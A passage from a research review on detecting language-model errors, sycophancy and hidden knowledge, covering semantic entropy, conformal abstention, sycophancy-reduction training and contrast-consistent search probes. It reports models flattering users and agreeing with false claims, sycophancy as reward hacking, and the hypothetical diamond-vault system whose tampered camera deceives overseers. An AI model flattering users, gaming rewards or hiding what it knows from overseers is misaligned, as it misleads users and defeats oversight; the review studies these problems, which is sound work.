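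On datasets they weren't trained on, these probes predicted errors better than probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. They led on average by 2 to 10 AUROC points (out of 100), depending on the model. On familiar datasets, the two kinds performed about equally well. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty is easier to read from its activations because it is a property of the model itself, whereas correctness depends on an outside answer key. The probes still performed worse than full sampling.

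### Variation that isn't ignorance

Semantic entropy can be high even when every answer is right. A model asked to name a European capital, for example, may answer London one time and Paris the next. Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is variation inherent in the thing predicted, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing information. Farquhar and colleagues did not try to separate the two, but they used questions with reference answers, where conflicting replies usually indicate missing knowledge.

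Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto had proposed a way to separate the two that February. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, started from the idea that a student who already knows the subject gains nothing by peeking at a neighbour's answer. They train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question, and let it see the first while it predicts the second. The measure of its ignorance about an answer y is

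V = p(y) × (p(y | y) − p(y)),

where p(y) is the probability it gives to y unaided, and p(y | y) is the probability it gives to y after seeing that the first answer was y.

If a model predicting a coin toss has learned that the coin is fair, it gives heads a probability of 0.5, and seeing one head doesn't change that, so V is 0. If the model can't distinguish between two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time, it still starts at 0.5. But after one head, the coin is probably the first, and the probability of another head rises by 0.32 to 0.82. V is then 0.5 × 0.32, or 0.16. Its square root, 0.4, equals the gap between the model's initial 0.5 and either coin's true probability of heads.

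Johnson and colleagues proved that this holds in general, provided the model's predictions about pairs are calibrated, meaning that outcomes it gives a 70% probability, for example, happen about 70% of the time. The method needs training data with two independent answers to each question, which ordinary web text rarely contains, whereas semantic entropy works on an existing chatbot without modification. The experiments used ambiguous pictures, an artificial language task and a navigation task on a grid.

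### Abstaining with a guaranteed error rate

A developer who uses an entropy score still has to choose the cut-off at which the model says "I don't know", as GopherCite's operators did with its reward score. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, presents a way to set the cut-off based on a limit on errors.

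Their system takes the model's likeliest answer, samples ten more, and asks the model itself how many of the ten agree with the first. It abstains if the count falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer collects n questions with known answers and picks the lowest one that satisfies

(n/(n + 1)) × L + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where L is the share of those questions that the system would answer wrongly and α is the highest acceptable error rate. With 99 questions and a limit of 10%, the threshold must leave no more than nine wrong answers. If later questions resemble the ones used for calibration, the average error rate then stays within the limit.

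The rate is a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer, so a system that meets a 10% limit but answers only half its questions could be wrong in a fifth of its answers.

The group tested this with Gemini Pro. One test used 4,000 puzzles about when a person could have visited some place. With a 10% limit and 3,200 questions for calibration, the system abstained on 11% of questions and answered 6.5% wrongly. Thresholds based on the probability of the answer's wording did considerably worse on these puzzles, which often drew long answers, but about as well on short trivia questions. The figures depend on an automatic grader, which could understate the true error rate on the puzzles by up to five percentage points.

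Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had two criticisms of the 2023 version of semantic entropy. It measures the spread of all the answers, so it doesn't directly settle whether to use a particular one. In the example with groups of six, three and one, the answer from the group of six may well be right. The 2023 formula also weighted every group equally, regardless of size, which would raise the 0.90 in that example to 1.34. The *Nature* paper weights groups by their probability, and OATML reported that this gave much better results.

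The DeepMind group acknowledged that counting agreement can't detect an error when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer. Calibration at least accounts for such errors. If a model is wrong in this way on well over 10% of the calibration questions, the only threshold that meets a 10% error limit is one that makes it decline every question.

### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy does not detect false answers that a model gives consistently. A model that gives a different opening year for a bridge each time gets a high score, as it should. A model that has learned the wrong year and repeats it every time scores 0. A model that has learned the right year also scores 0 if it gives visitors the same false year every time because a tour company told it to.

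Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not address models that are confidently wrong because of bad training or faulty reasoning, or that systematically mislead the user. OATML listed "'deliberate' deception" among the things it won't catch. In the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024), Farquhar said that AI's most dangerous failures come when a system is "confident and systematic". The researchers do claim progress on one part of scalable oversight, since the method can flag made-up answers that a human supervisor would find plausible.

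Later work suggests that semantic entropy misses many hallucinations because the sampled answers all agree. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) measured how often all the sampled answers to a question had the same meaning when the model was hallucinating. The share ranged from 39% of hallucinated cases on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of financial documents. Even a system that abstained whenever the answers differed in meaning would have missed these cases. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reported that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong.

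A model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly without having learned a falsehood. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found cases where models had the knowledge to answer correctly but gave wrong answers with high certainty and low semantic entropy. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models store facts they fail to recall. In *HACK* (2025), lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 produced more of these confident errors in Mistral models.

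Token probabilities can catch some of the hallucinations that semantic entropy misses. On six of seven datasets in *From Tokens to Semantics*, token uncertainty was typically higher for unanimous answers that were hallucinated than for those that were sound. But depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of the unanimous hallucinations had lower token uncertainty than the typical sound answer. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) instead trains models to vary their answers more.

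By 2026 semantic entropy had become a standard baseline for other methods, and researchers still used "confabulation" in the *Nature* paper's sense. Some read more into a low score than the evidence allows. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, takes low entropy as "suggesting factual grounding", though the calculation doesn't check answers against a source. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends the method as a "safety gate" for medical work. The method could stop a model that gives a different dose each time, but it would pass a model that had learned the wrong dose and gave it consistently.

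## Sycophancy and training on synthetic data

Sycophancy is when a language model adjusts its answer to agree with the user's stated view. A model may answer a question correctly ten times out of ten when asked neutrally, but wrongly ten times out of ten when the user has already endorsed the wrong answer. Semantic entropy would be zero in both cases. Sycophancy is hard to class as either error or deception, because the model may have the right answer and still give the wrong one, with no sign that it intends to mislead.

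In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) measured sycophancy in Google's models and tried to remove it through training. The first author, Jerry Wei, later led the work on the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator.

### Opinions and false sums

The first test came from a 2022 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues. It has 1,000 questions each on politics, philosophy and language-processing research. Before each question, the user gives a short biography that reveals their views. The questions have no correct answer, and when Wei and colleagues removed the biographies, the models showed no strong preference for the answers those users would have liked.

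The researchers tested PaLM in sizes from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, along with Flan-PaLM, a version that Google had trained further on tasks phrased as instructions (instruction tuning). The share of PaLM's answers that matched the user's view rose by 19.8 percentage points between the 8-billion and 62-billion models, and by another 10.0 between the 62-billion and 540-billion models. Instruction tuning raised it for every model, by 26.0 points for the smallest. The researchers suggest that larger models may be better at working out which answer fits the biography, and that instruction tuning may not teach a model to distinguish a user's opinions from their instructions.

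Agreeing with someone about politics isn't a factual error, so the second test used clearly false sums. The researchers took 2,500 additions of two numbers between 1 and 50 and multiplied each correct total by a random factor of at least 100,000, which gave claims such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When they asked the Flan-PaLM models for their opinion of these claims, all but the smallest disagreed nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers added a sentence in which a professor of mathematics agreed with the claim, all the models tended to switch to agreeing with it.

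### Claims that are true whatever the user thinks

To reduce sycophancy, Wei and colleagues generated training examples in which the user's opinion was unrelated to the truth. They started from 17 public datasets of labelled text. For example, one dataset labels "this movie is great" as positive sentiment, which yields a true claim (the sentence is positive) and a false one (it is not). A program then invented a user, a linguistics professor with a random name, age and university, who agreed or disagreed with the claim at random. The correct reply depended only on whether the claim was true. Since the professor was right about half the time, a model could not do well by always agreeing or always disagreeing.

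Each model trained only on claims that it had classified correctly when the prompt left out the professor's opinion. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, as with "foo + bar = baz", it has no way to predict whether the correct reply agrees with the professor. Training on many such examples can teach it to answer at random whenever a user states an opinion. Without this filter, the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM behaved erratically on the false sums, but with it, the model got nearly all of them right.

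The training took 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest. Afterwards, all but the smallest model rejected the false sums almost every time, whether or not the professor endorsed them, even though the new examples contained no mathematics.

The effect on opinion questions was smaller. The share of answers that matched the user's view fell by 4.7 to 10.0 points. For the smallest model it fell by 8.8 points, about a third of the increase from instruction tuning. The improvement was largest where the test questions resembled the training template. Training for more than 1,000 steps gradually made the models more sycophantic again.

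The smallest model began to agree with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suspect that it had passed the filter by guessing. A model that guesses between two options is right half the time, so the filter would keep half of the claims the model can't judge.

The remedy did little harm to performance on other benchmarks. Scores changed by −1.6 to +0.6 points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. An equal amount of ordinary instruction tuning changed them by −3.6 to +0.7 points.

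### Did the models know better?

Flan-PaLM's answers about the sums count as lies under Ren and colleagues' test, which compares a model's answers under pressure with its neutral ones. But the evidence that it knew the sums were false is weaker than it seems, because every sum in the test was false, and a model that disagreed with any sum it was shown would have scored 100%. In preliminary trials, the models, especially the small ones, could not reliably recognise true sums even when no user had given an opinion. Wei and colleagues suggest that it is easier to see that 49 + 48 is not 2 million than to see that it is 97, which is plausible for errors this large.

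The main test used only incorrect sums, so it doesn't show whether the retrained models would agree with a user who was right. A habit of contradicting people is less likely, because the training examples would have penalised it.

A model might also treat the professor's opinion as evidence. Deferring to an expert is often sensible on a hard question, though not on whether 1 + 1 = 956446. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes a definition by Atwell and colleagues that counts a shift as sycophantic only if it goes further than a rational reasoner would go on the same evidence. Researchers can't easily tell whether a model is treating the opinion as evidence by looking inside it, because a probe may pick up the opinion of a character in the prompt instead of what the model represents as true.

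The experiment also provides little evidence about whether training rewards models for agreeing. Wei and colleagues describe sycophancy as a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward, such as the preferences of human raters. But instruction tuning trained Flan-PaLM to reproduce example answers, and no rater had rewarded it for pleasing people. Its sycophancy must have had another source, perhaps the many conversations in its training text in which one person agrees with another.

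The evidence about rewards comes from other work. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed human choices between pairs of replies and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) reports that reward models trained on human feedback often reward sycophancy. An assistant trained with such a reward model benefits when a user welcomes a false answer, so its behaviour can meet Kenton and colleagues' definition of deception. Flan-PaLM also gave false answers that agreed with the user, but it did not benefit in this way.

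Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy is a form of deception. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and found that recent work mostly treats it as a pattern in a model's outputs and doesn't assume intention, which experimenters usually can't observe. But they cite a 2026 paper by Shi and colleagues that counts it as deception because it may leave users with false beliefs. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists deception among behaviours that might cause catastrophic harm and sycophancy among those that might cause lesser harm. Sycophancy may lead to deception, however. In a 2024 study that Ye and colleagues describe, Denison and colleagues found that models trained to seek approval in simple interactions could go on to pursue rewards in more strategic ways.

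### Training a model to match its own neutral answers

Wei and colleagues' method requires known correct answers and leaves out every question the model gets wrong. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) instead trained the model to match its own answer to a neutral version of the prompt. All five authors are at Google DeepMind, including Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the safety team's agenda.

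The researchers tried two methods. Chua and colleagues had developed the first, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). The model answers a plain multiple-choice question, such as "What is 2 + 2?" The researchers then add a remark in which the user says they like a wrong option, and train the model to give its original answer anyway.

The other method, activation consistency training (ACT), trains the model's internal activations from before it starts to answer. It reduces the average squared distance between the model's activations on the question with the remark and its original activations on the plain question. The average covers every layer and the closing text that the two prompts share. To check that matching activations would help, the researchers first overwrote the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with those from the plain question. The model then avoided the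 user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

The paper compared BCT and ACT with two existing methods on MMLU questions. One trains a model on answers from an older model, here GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other, direct preference optimisation, trains a model to prefer its neutral answer to its sycophantic one.

| Training | Gemma 3 27B: chose the user's wrong answer | Gemma 3 27B: accuracy on plain questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash: chose the user's wrong answer | Gemini 2.5 Flash: accuracy on plain questions |
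|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 81.4% | 14.0% | 90.3% |
| Older model's answers | 27.0% | 79.7% | 18.6% | 66.4% |
| Preference optimisation | 27.5% | 82.9% | 27.0% | 89.6% |
| ACT | 19.9% | 83.3% | 13.3% | 87.8% |
| BCT | 20.5% | 82.3% | 10.8% | 89.1% |

The two consistency methods worked about equally well on Gemma. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less sycophantic initially and improved less, and ACT hardly helped it. Some of Gemini's remaining failures are probably mistakes it would have made without the user's remark. If its errors on plain questions fall evenly across the three wrong options, it would choose the user's option by chance about 3% of the time before training and 4% after BCT. The share of answers attributable to the user's remark would then fall from roughly 11% to 7%.

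BCT and ACT seem to change models in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT reduced sycophancy even though the model's activations on the two versions of a question moved further apart. A model can therefore become less sycophantic without the internal change that ACT was designed to produce.

Consistency training teaches a model to keep the answer it gives to a neutral prompt, even if that answer is wrong. A model that wrongly believes a bridge opened in 1934 learns to keep saying 1934 when a user suggests 1913. That would count as an improvement in honesty on Ren and colleagues' test, but the user still gets the wrong year. The model might also keep saying 1934 to a user who correctly suggests 1931, since the user's suggestion was always wrong in training. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to ignore too much of what a user tells it, and that their tests for such side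 effects were not exhaustive.

### Sycophancy in Gemini

Google said Gemini 3 showed "reduced sycophancy" when it released the model in November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). An outside audit partly supports this claim. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight Gemini models on 350 prompts designed to invite sycophancy. The replies were scored from 1 (neutral) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement), with one of the eight models as the main judge. Without special instructions, the average was 1.90 for the Gemini 2.0 models, 2.64 for 2.5 and 2.01 for 3.0. The 3.0 models were thus much less sycophantic than the 2.5 models, but no better than the 2.0 models.

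Requests for praise were the hardest to resist, with an average score of 3.27. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.15 on them, and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 3.19. One user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and asked the model to call it a breakthrough. The model agreed and compared the user to Leonardo da Vinci. A test built on incorrect sums can't detect this kind of flattery, because it may contain no checkable claim.

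A short instruction to put truth above agreement and to challenge false premises lowered the average sycophancy score across all prompts from 2.21 to 1.16. A longer instruction, which made the model write out its reasoning first, lowered it only to 1.42. The models could evidently be less sycophantic than they were by default. But every prompt was designed to draw out sycophancy, so the audit can't show whether the instruction also made the models contradict users who were right.

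Keough, an independent researcher, chose Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview as that judge, and it gave its own replies the lowest average score of the eight models. DeepSeek V3 scored a sample of the replies 0.34 points lower on average than Gemini did, so the Gemini judge does not seem to have been lenient overall. The human check was weak because the five raters were Keough, three relatives and one other acquaintance. The comparison between generations is more reliable than the absolute scores.

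Gemini's sycophancy ranking against other companies' models depends heavily on which behaviour a test measures. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give way when a user disputes a fact, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures undue validation in personal advice. Of the 106 experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but the experts were divided on whether softened criticism or a reassuring tone counts as sycophancy.

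Google has since released several newer generations of Gemini, including Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn of 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. In November 2026, a UNESCO and University College London report found that all 15 models in one experiment gave up a significant share of their correct answers about the climate when the researchers objected. But *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) notes that the report gave no separate results for each model, so it can't show how Gemini compares.

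## Why unsupervised probes did not find what a model knows

Ren and colleagues' test for lying and the consistency training that followed it both rely on a model's answer to a neutral question, so neither works on a model that gives everyone the same false answer. Catching such a model would require finding out what it knows without relying on what it says. In *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk about work at Google DeepMind, Varma (2024) said the reason not to simply ask a model is that developers may train it to perform well without understanding how it does so, and would like another way to check its explanation.

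A probe trained on a model's internal activations might show what the model knows. But training a probe normally requires examples with known answers, and nobody has a list of what a model knows.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, gives the standard statement of this problem, using a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera still shows it in place. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have registered the tampering somewhere in its calculations,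 but people see only a safe diamond.

An obvious remedy is to train an extra output, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would supply the right answers in cases they understand, and the developers would hope that the reporter stayed honest in harder ones.

Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's picture of events into human terms, while the "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and people can't label those cases. If the labels contain mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

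Labels can also be wrong because they record what people know, which may differ from what the model knows. A probe trained on them may learn to predict what people consider true, regardless of what the model represents.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs only a set of yes/no questions, without labels for the correct answers. A program writes out each question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts are called a contrast pair. One is true and the other is false, even if the experimenter doesn't know which.

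The program runs both texts through the language model and records the activations at the last token. The most obvious difference between the activations comes from one text ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the program subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. The probe takes a weighted sum of the remaining numbers and converts it to a value between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the text is true.

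If p⁺ is the probe's value for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its value for the "No" text, training looks for weights that minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first loss is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also minimise this loss, so the second loss penalises pairs in which neither value is near 0. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the losses are 0.01 and 0.04. With both at 0.5, they are 0 and 0.25. To answer a question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 in the first example.

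The losses don't determine whether a high value means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues scored both interpretations against the correct answers and kept the more accurate one, though they outlined a way to choose without labels.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one label. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on it rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This could mean that UnifiedQA knew some of the answers it got wrong, but the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, since the models behaved much the same when the examples were answered correctly.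 Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on a model that was actively lying.

They argued that the result was knowledge because truth has to obey rules of logic, such as the one about denials, that few other features of a model are likely to satisfy.

### Two theorems

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues rejected that argument in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). Sebastian Farquhar, who also led the research on semantic entropy, co-led the work with Vikrant Varma and Zachary Kenton, the first author of DeepMind's 2021 paper on language agents.

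Their first theorem is that any yes/no feature of the questions can achieve a perfect score. Let h be 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, depending, for instance, on whether the question begins with a vowel. Let the probe give the value h to the "Yes" text and 1 − h to the "No" text. Then

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

The second line holds because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. Neither loss can be negative, so no probe can have a lower loss. The probe's answer is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h. It would answer "yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", because both questions begin with a vowel.

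The losses check the two versions of a question against each other, but they never check one question against another. The second theorem extends this to probes whose values aren't exactly 0 or 1. Take any probe, and choose any set of answers to the questions. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one, replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. The total loss stays the same, and the probe now gives the chosen answers. Ten questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and the losses can't distinguish between them. (This theorem uses a corrected confidence loss, the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The original rewarded values near 0 but not values near 1.)

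The theorems show that these probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that training would find one or that a weighted sum of activations could express it. For example, a model may well have no direction in its activations for whether a question begins with a vowel. Burns and colleagues could therefore still be right that few of the features a model represents, besides truth, would fit. That depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, so only experiments could settle the dispute.

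### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues used three models: Chinchilla (the model behind Sparrow), T5-11B, and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with two simpler methods that also use contrast pairs but ignore the rule about denials. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences between paired texts vary most, and k-means sorts the differences into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

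In the first experiment, the researchers gave Chinchilla film reviews from IMDb, using contrast pairs that labelled each review "positive" or "negative". With ordinary prompts, all three methods identified the sentiment well. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, no better than chance. PCA and k-means now separated the prompts by the added word, as did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

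A probe that responded only to the word "Banana" would fail the consistency test, because both texts in a pair end with the same word. The probe in the theorem passes because it responds to a combination of label and word, with a high value for "positive. Banana" and "negative. Shed" and a low value for "positive. Shed" and "negative. Banana". Subtracting the averages for "positive" and "negative" texts does not remove this combination. The intended probe also responds to a combination, since it should have a high value when the label matches the review. Ruling out the first probe while keeping the intended one requires knowing which feature is the distraction.

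The activations still encoded the reviews' sentiment, which was visible as a smaller grouping in the researchers' plots. A probe trained with labels also still worked, but the researchers measured its accuracy on its own training data, which can make a probe with so many adjustable weights look more accurate than it is.

The effect of the added words varied across models and datasets. PCA and k-means still did well on Chinchilla when the task was to identify the topic of a text. The added words also had less effect on the instruction-trained T5.

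The second experiment used a more natural distraction than ending questions with "Banana". The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and stated that she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With the instruction-trained T5, the researchers had to repeat her opinion several times to get a similarly clear result.

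The probe seems to have found the beliefs of a character, but in a footnote Farquhar and colleagues give another explanation that fits equally well. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once in Alice's opinion and once in the label, and the probe may only detect whether the two words match. The method missed the sentiment under either explanation, but if the probe was matching words, the experiment is not evidence that models represent what other people believe.

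The third experiment avoids this problem, because Alice never states an opinion on the text the model has to classify. The model had to choose between two possible topics for a text, after three examples of Alice doing the same. In the modified version, Alice is an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong answer whenever the topic is a company. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer. These probes did well on other topics, so they hadn't failed altogether. They differed from the others only in their random starting weights, and a developer without labels would have had no obvious way to tell which probes were right.

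That result held in fewer cases than the one with explicit opinions. PCA and k-means remained accurate on Chinchilla, and so did all the methods on the instruction-trained T5. On T5-11B, CCS seemed mostly to learn whether a text was about a company.

### Prompts and principal components

The fourth experiment compared three prompts that someone might reasonably choose, with no added distraction. Each asked whether an answer to one of TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions was true. With a plain prompt, the methods did poorly on Chinchilla. They did better when the prompt included instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, whether or not it presented them as instructions to a character called Professor Smith. The pattern was less clear in the other two models, and accuracy on T5-11B was mostly near chance.

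A method that detects knowledge might depend on such instructions, though Farquhar and colleagues argue that it shouldn't. Burns and colleagues had said that CCS works only if the model is actively evaluating whether the text is true, and an instruction to be literal might prompt it to do so. Calderon and colleagues later found that models can use a stored fact in one context and fail to recall it in another. The dependence is still a practical problem, because a developer without an answer key can't tell which prompt worked best, and so can't tell which probe to trust.

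Finally, the researchers compared the predictions of CCS and PCA. If two methods are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 58% of questions (0.7² + 0.3²). In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than this kind of calculation predicted. Even two good methods would show some of this extra agreement, since both would tend to fail on hard questions. A more important result is that PCA does nearly as well as CCS without using the consistency rule, scoring 70.1% to CCS's 71.2% in Burns and colleagues' own results.

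Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, later trained probes on Llama 2 with the two losses together and with each one alone.

| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence loss only | Consistency loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Locations of cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
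| IMDb reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The consistency loss, which was supposed to pick out truth, had little effect by itself. CCS's results came mostly from the confidence loss. Schouten and Bloem found that this loss pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, because extreme probabilities require large weighted sums. CCS therefore tends to find whatever is most prominent, as PCA does. In these datasets the most prominent difference within a pair was usually whether the text was true, because the researchers had written the pairs to differ in that way.

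### Could one list the candidates?

Collin Burns had anticipated part of the objection. He suggested that even if several features look like truth, there may be few enough to find them all and then identify the one that represents the model's knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that only a few features in a model are consistent in the way that knowledge is. A model trained to predict text from the internet benefits from representing what many kinds of people believe, including political groups, followers of various superstitions and famous individuals. Each set of beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. Requiring a probe to obey further rules of logic, such as those for "and" and "or", would rule out features that track irrelevant words like "banana" and "shed", but not those that track the beliefs of a coherent character. The researchers present this argument as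 speculation. Their experiments involved one character, whose opinions the prompt stated or described.

Even a short list of candidates might not be enough. Developers could test the candidates on questions with known answers and discard any that represented a superstition. They couldn't discard the human simulator this way, because it agrees with the model's knowledge on every question that people can judge correctly. At most, they could look for disagreements between the remaining candidates and treat each one as a warning.

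Schouten and Bloem's results give some support to the idea of a list. Their version of the method produces a series of directions, ranked by how strongly each one separates the two texts in a pair. They tried it on COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects on which CCS averaged only 59%. The top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, such as guests being gracious or going hungry. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time. So the probe did pick up a distraction nobody had planted, and truth was probably next on the list. But the researchers needed COPA's answer key to measure the second direction's accuracy. They consider it partly an advantage that CCS finds other features, because this makes the method useful for studying features besides truth.

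### Whether the critique held

Others had already found weaknesses in CCS. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, published in March 2023, reported several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy, so a good score didn't identify a unique "truth" direction. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* pointed out that Burns and colleagues had used equal numbers of questions with each answer. An unequal mix could make the method fail, and only someone who knows the answers can make sure the mix is equal.

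*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a repair that sorts the contrast pairs into groups with similar activations and subtracts the averages within each group. If all the "Banana" texts fall into one group, this removes the distraction. The method improved accuracy in several settings, but it depends on the distraction determining the groups, since subtracting the averages from groups based on the correct answer would remove the answer instead.

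In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far, comparing CCS and PCA with several other ways of getting correct answers from a model without labels for the task. One was easy-to-hard training, in which a probe learns from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger and is then used on harder questions. They used the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

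On school mathematics problems, a remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. A distraction therefore has to be prominent to lower accuracy much, which fits Farquhar and colleagues' explanation.

A more realistic test used politicians' statements and other claims that the website PolitiFact had checked. Even when the prompt asked whether a claim was accurate, the predictions matched the claim's political leaning better than its accuracy. This was true of every method tested that used no labels for the task, including easy-to-hard training, except for ensembles that combined many PCA directions. So the problem extends beyond CCS, even to methods that use some labels.

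The results were mixed when the training set had unequal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. CCS and PCA did much worse on mathematics when every solution in the training set was correct, but as well or better when every solution was wrong, which surprised the researchers. The researchers also tested how well the methods separated malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on sets that were at least 99% safe, as real logs would be. Only easy-to-hard training had an AUROC above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the larger model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

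When the researchers mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics. Ensembles and combinations of methods helped in some tests, but none worked reliably on all of them. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no answers to check against.

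Newer unsupervised methods have the same limit. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one that searches for a set of true/false labels that are logically consistent and predictable from one another by the model. Its developers tested it on a task they expected it to fail, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. A method of this kind can recover a concept that is already prominent in the model, but it can't guarantee that this is the concept the developer wants.

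Despite the critique, some researchers still treat CCS's output as a belief. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) describes it as a model's internal estimate of whether a proposition is true. The theorems don't support that reading without separate evidence that the probe has found truth in that specific case.

Probes trained with some labels have done better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that such probes worked reasonably well on new kinds of question. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors in certain contexts. Simple probes could recover the right answer from the activations even where the model gave the wrong one, including on problems harder than those in the probes' training data. This is encouraging, but the researchers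 had themselves put both the knowledge and the errors into the models. A model that learned to mislead people on its own might represent the truth differently, and for questions people cannot answer, there would be no labels to check the probes against.

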